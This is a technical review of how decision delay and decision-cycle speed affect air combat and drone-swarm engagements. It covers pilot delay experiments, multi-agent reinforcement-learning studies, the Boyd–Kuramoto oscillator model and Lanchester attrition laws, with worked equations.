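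Each pilot flew 12 one-against-one fights, for a total of 348. The fights covered six levels of delay, from zero to 1.25 seconds in quarter-second steps, and two starting conditions. High-speed fights began with the aircraft 3.5 nautical miles apart, pointing at each other at 450 knots. Low-speed fights began with them side by side, 2,000 feet apart, at 250 knots. The pilots did not know which delay they had, and the order of delays varied from pilot to pilot. Software flew the opposing aircraft at its expert setting, with no added delay.

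Thirtyacre scored pilots by position instead of counting kills. A pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it scored 1, and one directly in front scored −1. He recorded the score three times near the end of each fight.

A delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the average score by 0.406 in high-speed fights and by 0.470 in low-speed fights. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no statistically significant difference in either, though 29 pilots could have been too few to detect a small loss. The pilots often didn't notice this shorter delay. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

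In low-speed fights, the score fell steadily as the delay grew. In high-speed fights it levelled off, with no significant difference between delays of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 seconds. Thirtyacre argues that a pilot in a fast fight can hold one long turn and adjust only its tightness, and that the delay is noticeable only when the pilot changes something. A slow fight requires constant changes of direction, and pilots flying with a delay kept rolling too far or not far enough.

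The levelling off didn't last. The high-speed score fell by 0.197 over the first full second of delay and by another 0.209 over the final quarter of a second. Cutting the delay from 1.25 seconds to 1.0 would therefore have recovered slightly more of the score than removing the remaining second.

The scores also depend on the aircraft. Thirtyacre gave the pilots a better aircraft than their opponent's, as a future unmanned fighter might be, and at high delays they used that advantage to get out of bad positions. They pulled up to 11 g, while the opponent never exceeded 7.3. On average they could still hold an offensive position at the longest delay. Thirtyacre argues that in an evenly matched fight, where the score would be near zero without delay, the same drop in score would leave the delayed pilot in a highly defensive position and probably lead to defeat. This is plausible, but he did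 not test it. Skill also mattered, since one pilot averaged 0.668 with a delay of 1.25 seconds.

Thirtyacre concludes that a delay in the equipment acts much like slow decision-making. He describes pilots flying with a delay as stuck in a cycle of orienting, deciding and acting until a manoeuvre came out right, and only occasionally looking at the wider situation again. These pilots were struggling to control their own aircraft, whereas an autonomous drone steers itself through an on-board controller with almost no delay, and information from elsewhere reaches it late. Thirtyacre's proposals for remote pilots go some way towards this arrangement. He would have the aircraft manage its own speed and give the pilot a display that predicts where the aircraft is about to be.

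### Deciding less often

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat*, varied the rate of decisions instead of the delay. They trained a program to fly a simulated F-16 by having it fight earlier versions of itself. The program's outer loop chooses how the aircraft should roll, pitch and accelerate, and its inner loop moves the control surfaces every 0.04 seconds to carry this out.

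Chai and colleagues then had the finished program fight a copy of itself. The copy made an outer-loop decision every 0.25 seconds, while the other aircraft decided every 0.1, 0.25, 1.0 or 4.0 seconds. At the first three intervals, both aircraft were destroyed, which counted as a draw. At 4.0 seconds, the slower one was shot down.

This is much weaker evidence than the pilot experiment. Chai and colleagues show one flight path for each interval, although elsewhere in the paper they ran 64 fights to estimate a win rate. The program was also very aggressive, and fights between two copies could easily end with both destroyed. A draw could therefore hide a real difference in position that a graded score like Thirtyacre's would have shown.

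The two sets of results are roughly comparable because an event waits, on average, half a decision interval before the program can respond. The four intervals therefore add average waits of 0.05, 0.125, 0.5 and 2 seconds. The first two are below the quarter of a second that Thirtyacre's pilots barely noticed, and the third is within the range where delay had little effect on his high-speed fights. The fourth is longer than any delay at which the pilots could reliably control their aircraft. The agreement may be partly luck, since Chai's inner loop kept the aircraft stable and Thirtyacre's pilots had no such help.

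### Where a delay starts to matter

Both experiments suggest a threshold of delay below which reducing the delay further brings little or no benefit. One reason is that most tasks tolerate some error. Suppose a drone has to keep a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second in its camera's view, which extends 20 metres to either side of where the camera points. If the drone doesn't predict the vehicle's movement, it can tolerate a delay of 20 divided by 30, or about 0.67 seconds. Reducing the delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds therefore gains it nothing, but increasing the delay to 1 second loses the vehicle.

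The threshold therefore depends on the task. An aircraft at 450 knots travels 58 metres in a quarter of a second, but that delay made no measurable difference to pilots manoeuvring over thousands of feet. Drones flying close together have far less room. Mikołajczyk and colleagues gave their drones a safety margin of 0.4 metres, which two drones closing at 4 metres per second use up in a tenth of a second. *RVC-NMPC* (2025) simulated four agile drones avoiding one another, and its method coped with message delays of up to 50 milliseconds and message rates down to ten a second. Ten messages a second add an average wait of 50 milliseconds, so the two limits correspond to data of about the same age.

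Both dogfight experiments pitted one aircraft against another, so neither tested coordination within a swarm. A swarm's delay could be well below the threshold for flying but well above the one for coordinating.

### Delay in team combat

More recent work varies delay in fights between teams, mostly in computer games. In *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard test in which learned policies control a small team of units against the game's scripted opponent. They made each unit see the other units as they had been several time steps earlier. They compared a team trained without delay with one trained to reconstruct the current situation from old observations. The table shows the percentage of fights each team won, out of 1,280 per setting.

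| Fight | Training | No delay | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 5 | Without delay | 99.7 | 64.6 | 26.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 against 5 | With delay and prediction | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 80.0 |
| 5 against 6 | Without delay | 84.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 against 6 | With delay and prediction | 86.3 | 85.2 | 79.9 | 51.8 |
| 6 against 8 | Without delay | 92.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
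| 6 against 8 | With delay and prediction | 94.1 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 6.2 |

The same two-step delay eliminated about a third of the unprepared team's wins in one fight and nearly all of them in the other two. Prediction recovered most of the lost wins at short delays and fewer at long ones, as in the position example.

Some of the collapse occurred because the team had never trained with delays. In the three-against-five fight, a team trained with delays but without prediction won 65% of the time with an eight-step delay, compared with 0.1% for the team trained without delay. But in the other two fights, teams trained with delays alone hardly ever won, even when Fu and colleagues tested them without delay. The measured effect of delay therefore depends partly on how well the software was prepared for it.

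Fu and colleagues delayed information about both friends and enemies. Golembeski, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Model-Based Diffusion*, delayed only the messages between teammates, in simulated dogfights with up to six F-16s a side. Each aircraft refined its plan in 50 steps, and receiving teammates' plans up to 30 steps late hardly changed the win rate. In six-against-six fights, aircraft that planned separately won about 25% more often than a team with one central planner and the same total computing effort, even though the central planner had no message delay.

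This is good evidence that a team can coordinate with slightly old messages, but the conditions were mild. No delay exceeded 50 milliseconds, and each aircraft knew the enemy's current state and steering rules. Delay did more damage when Golembeski and colleagues tested cars racing in formation, where each car's best plan depends more on what the others do. A swarm whose members mostly work separately should likewise lose less from late messages than one whose members have to act together.

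*Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether a late message is still worth using by comparing it both with no message and with the same information on time. A message's score is its gain over no message minus a weighted penalty for lateness. The penalty measures how differently the receiving unit would act if the information were current, so a late message that leads to the same action incurs no penalty. A unit asks a teammate for information only when it predicts a positive score. In tests with delays, across StarCraft fights and simpler cooperative tasks, this method did better on average than the other communication methods tested.

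None of these team experiments varies the delay on both sides, so they measure what a team loses by being late but not what it gains by being earlier than its opponent. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) covers more than two million simulations, including battles between two swarms, but leaves communication delays to future work.

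## Representing a lead as an angle between two decision cycles

The central variable in the Boyd–Kuramoto model is how far one side's decision cycle is ahead of the other's. None of the delay experiments has such a variable. The model treats each agent as a clock hand going round its decision cycle, and a side's phase lead is the angle between its average hand and its opponent's.

Most of the model's developers have worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, a government research agency. They adapted equations that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto wrote to explain how linked oscillators fall into step, as an audience does when its clapping becomes rhythmic. *C2 and the Kuramoto Model* (Dekker, 2017) lists applications to military organisations from 2007 onwards, and slides from the International C2 Institute (2019) trace the two-sided version to a 2012 conference.

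Later work builds on a 2015 paper by Kalloniatis and Zuparic, *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, which the journal *Physica A* published in 2016. They based their model on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's cycle of perceiving, processing, deciding and acting, and gave rival firms and political parties as examples. Boyd's name appears in the title of a later paper by Demazy, Kalloniatis and Alpcan (2018), *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Boyd-Kuramoto Model*.

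### One clock hand per agent

An agent's phase is 0° when it begins to observe and 360° when it finishes the cycle and begins the next. Without influence from other agents, its phase advances at a steady rate, called its natural frequency, which represents the agent's own decision speed. Teammates speed it up or slow it down towards their own phases, so a side tends to work in step. The agent also adjusts its speed to try to stay a set angle ahead of its opponents. The papers call this target lead "frustration", after materials in which conflicting forces keep the atoms from settling into a simple arrangement.

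For a Blue agent i and a Red agent k, the phases change at these rates:

Blue: dβᵢ/dt = ωᵢ − σ Σⱼ sin(βᵢ − βⱼ) − ζ Σₖ sin(βᵢ − ρₖ − φ)

Red: dρₖ/dt = νₖ − σ′ Σₗ sin(ρₖ − ρₗ) − ζ′ Σᵢ sin(ρₖ − βᵢ − ψ)

In each line, the first sum covers the teammates the agent is linked to, and the second covers the opponents it is linked to. The table gives the meaning of each symbol and its value in Kalloniatis and Zuparic's main example.

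| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β, ρ | Phase of a Blue agent, phase of a Red agent | 21 agents a side |
| ω, ν | Natural frequency | Between 0 and 1, with means of 0.503 for Blue and 0.551 for Red |
| σ, σ′ | Internal coupling, the strength of the pull from teammates | 8 for Blue, 0.5 for Red |
| ζ, ζ′ | Cross-coupling, the strength of the response to opponents | 0.4 for both, over 16 links |
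| φ, ψ | Target lead of Blue, target lead of Red | Varied |

The sine makes each pull zero when the agent is at its target point in the cycle. The pull speeds the agent up if it is behind that point and slows it down if it is ahead. It is strongest when the agent is 90° away and weakens beyond that, reaching zero at half a cycle.

Kalloniatis and Zuparic chose to represent a lead as an angle because they see no advantage in repeatedly getting a full cycle ahead of an opponent. In their model, a side therefore gets no direct credit for deciding twice as often as its opponent, only for its position in the decision cycle.

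In *Adversarial Decisions on Complex Dynamical Systems using Game Theory* (Cullen, Alpcan and Kalloniatis, 2022), each agent averages the pull from its teammates instead of adding it up, so an agent with many links isn't pulled harder than one with few. The same internal coupling therefore has a different effect here than in models that add the pulls.

### Measuring agreement within a side

An average hand means little if a side's agents are scattered around the circle. The model measures synchronisation by treating each agent's phase as an arrow of length 1, averaging the arrows, and taking the length of the result. For N agents this is:

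O = √[(Σ cos β)² + (Σ sin β)²] / N

O is 1 if all the phases are identical and 0 if they are spread evenly around the circle. It is also 0 if half the agents share one phase and the other half share the opposite phase, so a low value doesn't distinguish a scattered side from one that has split into two tight groups.

High synchronisation values can also be misleading. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) starts its simulations with each side's 21 agents spaced evenly over a quarter of the circle. This gives a synchronisation of 0.89, although the first agent is a quarter of a cycle ahead of the last.

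### From 42 hands to one angle

With 21 agents a side, the model has 42 linked equations, and in general only a computer can solve them. But if both sides are well synchronised, one equation for the angle between them is enough.

Start by averaging the Blue equation over all N Blue agents. The pulls between teammates cancel, because whatever one agent gains from another, the other loses. The natural frequencies average to Blue's mean. If the phases on each side are nearly equal, every cross-link also contributes nearly the same pull. With L cross-links, the average pull on Blue is a sin(D − φ), where a = ζL/N and D is Blue's average phase minus Red's. The same steps for Red's M agents give b = ζ′L/M. The two averages then change at these rates:

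Blue's average: (Blue's mean frequency) − a sin(D − φ)

Red's average: (Red's mean frequency) + b sin(D + ψ)

Subtracting the second from the first, and writing w for Blue's mean frequency minus Red's, gives:

dD/dt = w − a sin(D − φ) − b sin(D + ψ)

Expanding the two sines and collecting terms gives the form in which the papers use it:

dD/dt = w − C sin D + S cos D

C = a cos φ + b cos ψ

S = a sin φ − b sin ψ

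When C is positive, its term pulls the lead toward zero. S is positive when Blue pushes harder than Red to get ahead, either because its target produces a stronger push or because it responds more strongly to its opponent. Internal coupling does not appear because it matters only for keeping each side together, which this equation assumes.

Average phases can be misleading when D is computed from a simulation. If one of 21 Blue agents gains a full lap on its teammates, its place on the circle is unchanged, but its accumulated phase is 360° higher and Blue's average rises by 17°. Kalloniatis and Zuparic note this ambiguity, which is harmless while each side's agents stay close in phase.

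### When a lead holds

A lead is constant when dD/dt is zero. To see when that is possible, combine the two trigonometric terms into one:

dD/dt = w − R sin(D − δ), where R = √(C² + S²)

Here δ is the angle whose cosine is C/R and whose sine is S/R. The last term can be anything from −R to R, so it can cancel w only if R is at least as large as w, ignoring the sign of w. A constant lead therefore exists only when:

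C² + S² ≥ w²

The lead can stay constant only if the pulls between the sides are strong enough to make up the difference in their natural speeds. When they are stronger than that, there are two constant leads, and only D = δ + arcsin(w/R) is stable. If D drifts slightly above this value, dD/dt turns negative and brings it back. At the other constant lead, on the far side of the circle, a small drift grows. If C² + S² equals w², the two merge into one, and a small push in the wrong direction is enough to lose it.

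If C² + S² is smaller than w², the naturally faster side keeps lapping the slower one, once every 2π/√(w² − C² − S²) time units. The angle changes slowly where the pulls nearly cancel the speed difference and quickly elsewhere, so when C² + S² is only slightly smaller than w², a short record can easily look like a lasting lead.

*Gaussian noise and the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model* (Holder, Zuparic and Kalloniatis, 2016) describes the equation as a tilted landscape of hills and valleys, in which D behaves like a marble that settles in a valley. A larger speed difference tilts the landscape further until the valleys disappear. Even while the valleys remain, random disturbances can knock the marble over a hill, and one side then slips a whole lap before the lead returns.

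The condition is demanding in the earlier example, where Blue completes a cycle in two seconds and Red in three. Blue's hand turns at 180° per second and Red's at 120°, so w is 60° per second. Without any pull, Blue laps Red every six seconds, which is how often the timeline repeated. For the lead to stay constant, the pulls would have to change the sides' relative speed by 60° per second, half of Red's natural speed.

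### A slower side with a 1.8° lead

In Kalloniatis and Zuparic's example, Blue is a hierarchy with one leader, four deputies and 16 subordinates. Red is a random network in which any two agents have a 40% chance of a link. Each Blue subordinate is linked to one Red agent, which leaves five agents on each side with no opponent. Blue has much stronger internal coupling because a hierarchy has few links and is hard to synchronise.

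Frequencies are in radians per time unit, and a full circle is 2π radians, so Blue's mean frequency of 0.503 gives a cycle of 12.5 time units and Red's 0.551 gives one of 11.4. Blue is slower, with w = −0.048. The sides are equal in size and cross-coupling, so a and b are both 0.4 × 16/21, or 0.305.

Ahern and colleagues ran this example with a target lead of 45° for Blue and 30° for Red. The constants are then:

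C = 0.305 × (cos 45° + cos 30°) = 0.479

S = 0.305 × (sin 45° − sin 30°) = 0.063

C² + S² is 0.234, about a hundred times w², so a stable lead exists. R is 0.484 and δ is 7.5°, so the lead is 7.5° + arcsin(−0.048/0.484) = 7.5° − 5.7° = 1.8° in Blue's favour.

Blue is ahead because its target is higher. When the two sides have equal cross-coupling, as here, δ is half the difference between their targets, plus or minus a term that depends on the speed difference. If both sides aimed for 0°, Red would lead by 4.5°.

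A reader who checks this example against the paper has to be careful about who owns which target. One sentence in Ahern and colleagues assigns the target labelled BR to Red. But their equation puts it in Blue's line, and their list of parameters agrees with the equation. If the sentence were right, Red would have the 45° target and would lead by 13.2°. Ahern and colleagues also report that Blue wins the simulated battle with these settings, which fits the equation. (A different slip appears in Cullen, Alpcan and Kalloniatis (2023), *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Decision Making in a Complex Sociophysical System*, where the printed definition gives target leads to pairs of teammates and none to opponents, contrary to the surrounding text.)

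The lead is also tiny, at half a per cent of a cycle, or 0.015 seconds in a three-second cycle. Whether so small a lead matters depends on how a model converts leads into losses.

Both sides also speed up. Once the lead has settled, both hands turn at 0.712 radians per time unit, 41% faster than Blue's natural speed and 29% faster than Red's. Each side is short of its target and speeds up to reach it, but neither can because the other does the same. The model includes neither a penalty for this extra speed nor a source for it. Real drones whose cycle consists mostly of radio delay and movement could not go 41% faster by aiming further ahead.

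### Lapping and aiming too far ahead

If both sides aim for 90°, C is zero because cos 90° is zero, and S is zero because the two pushes cancel. The equation reduces to dD/dt = −0.048. Neither side can hold a constant lead, and Red laps Blue every 2π/0.048 ≈ 131 time units.

The sides still react to each other. When they are level, each is 90° short of its target and speeds up by 0.305. When they are half a cycle apart, each slows down by 0.305. Because their speeds always change by the same amount, the angle between them changes as if they weren't reacting.

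The table gives the result of the equation for several pairs of targets, with everything else as in the example.

| Blue's target | Red's target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | Red leads by 4.5° |
| 45° | 30° | Blue leads by 1.8° |
| 30° | 45° | Red leads by 13.2° |
| 90° | 0° | Blue leads by 39° |
| 148° | 0° | Blue leads by 57° |
| 165° | 0° | Blue leads by 45° |
| 175° | 0° | No lead holds, and Red laps Blue every 157 time units |
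| 90° | 90° | No lead holds, and Red laps Blue every 131 time units |

Kalloniatis and Zuparic fixed Red's target at zero and found that Blue does best by aiming for about 148°, which gives it a lead of about a sixth of a cycle. A higher target reduces the lead, and the lead breaks down when the target reaches about 171°. Because only Blue's target varies, this result doesn't yet cover a contest in which both sides choose.

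Kalloniatis and Zuparic compared the single equation with simulations of all 42 agents. The results matched on the size of the lead and on where it breaks down. Just past that point, the lap times differed, but the match improved again for higher targets.

This is good evidence that the simplification works for this example, but it is less certain that it works in general. The two sides' mean speeds differ only because of one random draw of frequencies. Holder, Ahern and their colleagues reuse the same means and the same types of network, so their papers extend the analysis of one case but don't show how common its results are.

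### When one side comes apart

The single equation fails when a side no longer has a meaningful average. Kalloniatis and Zuparic produced this failure by setting both targets to 45° and raising the cross-coupling. The 16 Red agents with opponents followed Blue more and more closely, while the five without opponents lost synchrony with them and with one another. Red's internal coupling, at 0.5, was too weak to hold the two groups together. Above a cross-coupling of 4.2, the angle between the groups no longer settled.

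Blue stayed together throughout but gained hardly any lead, since the angle between Blue and the Red agents facing it shrank towards zero. Blue did break up Red's coordination, which is closer to Boyd's idea of isolating an opponent's parts from one another than to getting ahead of the opponent. A model that outputs only the phase lead would not show this.

Holder and colleagues added random disturbances to the model and found that these disturbances can restore order. In one case, Red split without disturbances but synchronised better when the tightly coupled Blue side had them. So randomness in an opponent's behaviour doesn't necessarily worsen a side's coordination, at least in these equations.

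### Adding a third side

A contest may also involve a group that neither side is trying to beat. In *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (2020), Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues add such a group, called Green. It responds to Blue and Red but has no target lead over either. Their example is Afghanistan after 2001, with coalition forces as Blue, the Taliban as Red and wider Afghan society as Green.

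Blue and Red are as before, and Green is a well-connected network of 21 agents with identical natural frequencies of 0.5. Green has five links to Blue, all through the leader and deputies, and 16 to Red. Reducing each side to its average now gives two equations instead of one. The first describes Blue's lead over Green, and the second describes Green's lead over Red. Only Blue has a target lead above zero, and that lead is over Red.

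With a coupling of 0.2 between Green and the other two, all three sides settle at constant angles as long as Blue's target is below 107°. Between 107° and 156° they don't all settle. At 126°, for example, Blue and Red keep a constant angle while Green swings back and forth relative to both. Above 156° the angles settle again, with Green ahead of Blue. In the two-sided model, Blue's lead doesn't break down until its target reaches about 171°, so adding the neutral group lowers the target at which the lead fails.

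(These thresholds require the Blue–Red coupling to stay at 0.4, as the text of the paper states. The simplified equations in print let it vary with Green's coupling, and with that change they have a stable solution at 126°, where the paper reports none.)

Zuparic and colleagues interpret Green's lead as a warning that a side trying to get too far ahead of its competitor may let a neutral party get ahead of it. They also see a possible opportunity, since the side might accept this to win the neutral party's trust. The geometry suggests a simpler explanation. At a target of 90°, Blue is 96° ahead of Green, and this lead grows to nearly 140° as the target rises towards 107°. At a target of 162°, the equations put Green 163° ahead of Blue, which on a circle is the same as Blue being 197° ahead of Green, so Green seems to lead only because Blue's lead has grown past 180°.

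That explanation doesn't cover the result for stronger coupling and a Blue target close to 180°, where Green is ahead by only a small angle. Leads near half a cycle are still ambiguous in this family of models, because the angle doesn't record which side has completed more cycles.

### Is a decision cycle a smooth circle?

The model gives each agent one phase, which moves smoothly and returns to where it began. This fits only part of a headquarters' work. *Process versus Battle-Rhythm* (Kalloniatis, Macleod and La, 2009) distinguishes planning, which follows a business process, from monitoring and control, which run in cycles on several time scales. One angle can represent the dominant cycle, known as the battle rhythm, but not the whole organisation. Small Wars Journal's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* reports a similar objection from the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, who argued that Boyd's diagram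 contains so much feedback that it is a set of stages with many loops.

A similar problem arises with the pair of drones in the earlier timing example, which took 0.8 seconds from image to movement but started on a new image every tenth of a second. They had eight cycles in progress at once, each with its own phase. An analyst could choose one, such as the phase of the latest image, but the lead would then depend on that choice. The model suits a swarm better when the work comes in rounds, such as dividing up an area.

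The angle also doesn't correspond to particular steps. The equation doesn't mark where observing ends and orienting begins, and 90° is just a quarter of the cycle time at a steady speed. In the timing example, the radio message alone would take up 135°. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that Boyd's loop is open to several interpretations, and that NATO developed its own cycle of collecting, decision-making and effecting partly for this reason. The Boyd–Kuramoto equation would fit that cycle equally well, so a good fit to data would not be evidence for Boyd's four steps.

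Kalloniatis, McLennan-Smith and Roberts (2020), in *Modelling distributed decision-making in Command and Control using stochastic network synchronisation*, apply a one-sided version of the model with random disturbances to people working together. Slides from the International C2 Institute describe the work as using data from a headquarters. This supports the part of the equation about teammates but doesn't test the part about opponents, on which any claim about a lead depends. Even for teammates, Dekker concludes that the Kuramoto model has no counterpart for many properties of synchronisation that matter in command and control.

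### Reading the opponent's phase

Each agent in the model responds to its opponents' exact current phases. In a real contest, neither side has the other's logs, so it may see an opponent act only once per cycle and has to guess the phase in between. The model's agents make much finer corrections than such observations would allow. In the 1.8° example, they remove most of a disturbance to the lead within about a quarter of a cycle.

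Research on controlling oscillators has the same requirement. Nagahama, Miyazato and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial control of synchronization in complex oscillator networks*, show that small, well-chosen nudges to the phases can break up synchronisation in a network or strengthen it. Their method needs real-time access to the system's state. A follow-up, *Analytical foundation for adversarial synchronization control in oscillator networks* (2026), derives the effect mathematically and checks it on three kinds of network. The nudges are effective because they are chosen using the phases, which an opponent has good reason to hide.

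If Blue reads Red's phase late, it sees Red further back than Red really is and settles for a smaller lead. In the equation, once the lead is constant, the delay has exactly the same effect as lowering Blue's target by the angle Red travels in that time. Both hands in the example turn at about 40° per time unit, so a delay of 0.1 time units effectively lowers Blue's target from 45° to about 41°, which is enough to eliminate the lead. That delay is about 1% of a cycle, or 0.03 seconds in a three-second cycle. If both sides read each other equally late, the two errors largely cancel and Blue keeps a small lead.

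A published lead of a degree or two is therefore a prediction about two real swarms only if the model also includes how well each side can observe the other. This would be easy to add because a constant misreading works like a delay, so deception could enter the equation as an error in the opponent's reading. If Blue could make its phase look 10° less advanced than it was, Red would in effect aim for 20° instead of 30°, and Blue's lead would grow from 1.8° to about 7°. That is almost as much as Blue would gain by raising its mean frequency to match Red's, which would give it a lead of 7.5°.

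## Turning a decision lead into battlefield losses

To show whether Blue's phase lead of 1.8° matters, a model has to connect that angle to something that decides a battle, usually attrition, the loss of vehicles or fighting strength. Ahern and colleagues combine the Boyd–Kuramoto equations with a much older model of combat losses and add a rule that the side further ahead in its cycle does more damage. The results depend heavily on the exact form of that rule.

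### Lanchester's square law

The older model comes from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, whose *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) contrasts fighting by sword with fighting by gun. With swords, one man usually faces one man, so a larger army can't use its extra numbers all at once. With guns, the whole of the larger force can fire together, and each member of the smaller force comes under heavier fire than he can return.

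Let X be Blue's strength and Y be Red's. Lethality is the number of enemy units that one unit destroys per unit of time, here p for Blue and q for Red. The losses are then:

dX/dt = −qY

dY/dt = −pX

Multiplying the first equation by pX and the second by qY makes their right-hand sides identical, so pX² − qY² stays constant throughout the fight. If both sides fight to the finish, the one with the larger product of lethality and squared numbers will therefore win, a result known as the square law.

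Suppose 1,000 Blue units meet 500 Red units of equal lethality. Blue wins with √(1,000² − 500²) = 866 left. If those 866 then meet another 500 Red units, Blue wins again with 707 left. Blue has lost 293 units while destroying a force as large as its own, because Red fought in two halves.

Under the law, better weapons also make up for smaller numbers less well than one might expect. Lanchester imagined a machine-gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen. Replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 such gunners, not 63, because the enemy aims at each gunner the fire it would otherwise have spread over four men. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives a similar example, in which a side with twice the numbers beats one that is three times as effective.

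Lanchester expected the law to suit air combat particularly well, since aircraft can attack from above and below and gunners aim at individual machines. If both sides instead fire into an area without aiming at individual targets, a linear law applies, and lethality counts as much as numbers. Lanchester also doubted that an equation could cover training or morale, and compared the attempt to judging wine by its weight. Ahern and colleagues attempt something similar by making lethality depend on the quality of command.

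### Adding the decision cycle

In their model, each side's lethality has two multipliers. One is the side's synchronisation, O, and the other depends on D, Blue's phase lead over Red:

dX/dt = −q × O(Red) × (1 − sin D)/2 × Y

dY/dt = −p × O(Blue) × (1 + sin D)/2 × X

When neither side leads, sin D is zero and both fight at half their full lethality. As Blue pulls ahead, its multiplier rises towards 1 and Red's falls towards 0. The full model also tracks each agent's strength separately and lets a side move strength around its network, but these two equations are enough to show how a decision lead affects losses.

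If both sides are fully synchronised and have equal weapons, and Blue holds a constant 30° lead, Blue's multiplier is 0.75 and Red's is 0.25, because the sine of 30° is 0.5. Blue is then three times as lethal as Red, which under the square law offsets a Red force √3, or about 1.73, times as large. 1,000 Blue units would therefore be an even match for about 1,732 Red ones.

The 1.8° lead from the earlier example has a much smaller effect on lethality. Its sine is about 0.031, which makes Blue 6.5% more lethal than Red. But if each side starts with a strength of 2,100 (100 for each of its 21 agents) and they fight to the finish, Red is wiped out and Blue has about 519 left. For equal forces, Blue's surviving fraction is √(2 sin D/(1 + sin D)), which rises very steeply as D increases from zero.

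| Blue's lead | Blue's lethality relative to Red's | Blue's survivors out of 2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 1° | 1.04 | 389 |
| 1.8° | 1.06 | 519 |
| 5° | 1.19 | 841 |
| 10° | 1.42 | 1,142 |
| 30° | 3 | 1,715 |
| 90° | Red does no damage | 2,100 |

A lead of half a per cent of a cycle therefore seems to save a quarter of the force. Most of that saving comes from fighting to the finish. When Red has lost a tenth of its strength and is down to 1,890, Blue has 1,903, a gap an observer could hardly notice. When Red is down to half, Blue has 1,142. The gap widens because every Red unit lost early is one that can't fire later, or as Lanchester put it, "any advantage secured by either side will tend to augment". If Red retreats after losing a tenth of its force, as a real commander or a sensible program might order, the 1.8° lead makes almost no difference.

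With so small a lead, Blue's advantage also disappears if its synchronisation is about 6% lower than Red's, for example 0.94 against 1. Anyone quoting a lead from this model should therefore include both synchronisation values.

### How much depends on the law of attrition

The square law itself is uncertain. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) likens Lanchester's equations to Newton's second law of motion, but MacKay reports that they fit data from real battles such as Kursk rather poorly. He thinks this is to be expected, since battles that leave good records are often a string of small engagements.

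Researchers have tried to improve the fit by defining fighting strength as lethality times numbers raised to a power other than two. The best-fitting exponents vary so widely that MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting a particular battle. One analysis he cites, covering a range of battles, implies an exponent of 0.7. A threefold advantage in lethality, such as the 30° lead provides, would then offset an opponent 4.8 times as numerous. With an exponent of 1, which is the linear law, it would offset one three times as numerous. The 1.8° lead, by contrast, brings less benefit under the linear law, which leaves the winner with only 128 survivors instead of 519.

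The choice of attrition equations matters for swarms too. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), the number of defenders needed against 50 attackers is 21, 52 or 65, depending on the equations.

Lanchester's equations are also less suited to small swarms, because they treat strength as a quantity that declines smoothly. He warned that a law based on averages fails when numbers are small. Suppose chance decides which side loses the next vehicle, with the odds set by each side's total lethality. A side with a 6.5% advantage in lethality then wins about 96% of fights to the finish when each side has 2,100 separate vehicles, but only about 57% when each has 21. The coordinated groups reported from Ukraine number in the tens at most, so a lead of a degree or two would be very hard to detect in their results, even if the rest of the model were right.

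### A hierarchy against a random network

The simulations by Ahern and colleagues set the hierarchy from the earlier example, Blue, against the random network, Red. Blue wins when its target is 45° and Red's is 30°, the same targets that give Blue the 1.8° lead.

The single equation for the lead is a good guide to which side should win with other targets, as long as both sides stay well synchronised. To overcome Red's faster natural speed and get ahead, Blue needs a target whose sine exceeds that of Red's by about 0.16. Against a Red target of 30°, Blue therefore has to aim for between 41° and 139°. Red leads and should win below that range. Red also leads just above it, but neither side holds a lead beyond about 141°.

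When neither side keeps its lead, the winner depends on when each side leads. Ahern and colleagues find that even a temporary early lead can decide the fight. The square law explains why. Suppose both sides have 1,000 units, each of which would destroy 0.04 enemy units per minute at full lethality. Blue leads by 30° for the first ten minutes, and Red leads by 30° for the next ten. After the first ten minutes, Blue has 915 units and Red has 714. Red then has the same advantage Blue had, but fewer units to use it with. After twenty minutes, Blue has 713 units and Red has 632. If neither side leads from then on, Blue wins with about 330 left.

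The same thing happens if both sides aim for 90°, where Red laps Blue every 131 time units. If they start level, Red has the advantage for the first 65 time units and Blue has it for the next 65. With equal forces, Red should win because it has the advantage first, and if the weapons are lethal enough, the battle may be over before Blue gains the advantage.

An early lead is decisive partly because lost units aren't replaced. McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties*, let both sides recruit replacements. In one run, Blue temporarily loses its decision advantage and Red's strength surges, but Blue then regains the advantage and wins. Red wins another run, and the researchers attribute the difference to Blue's target lead alone. But the settings printed with the two runs also make Blue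 much better at reducing Red's strength in the run it wins, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lead.

In the simplest version of the combined model, the phases affect the losses but not the reverse. Ahern and colleagues also consider a version in which losses weaken a side's hold on its opponent's cycle. This can reverse the course of a battle. In one run, Blue is ahead until about time 700, but Red then destroys it.

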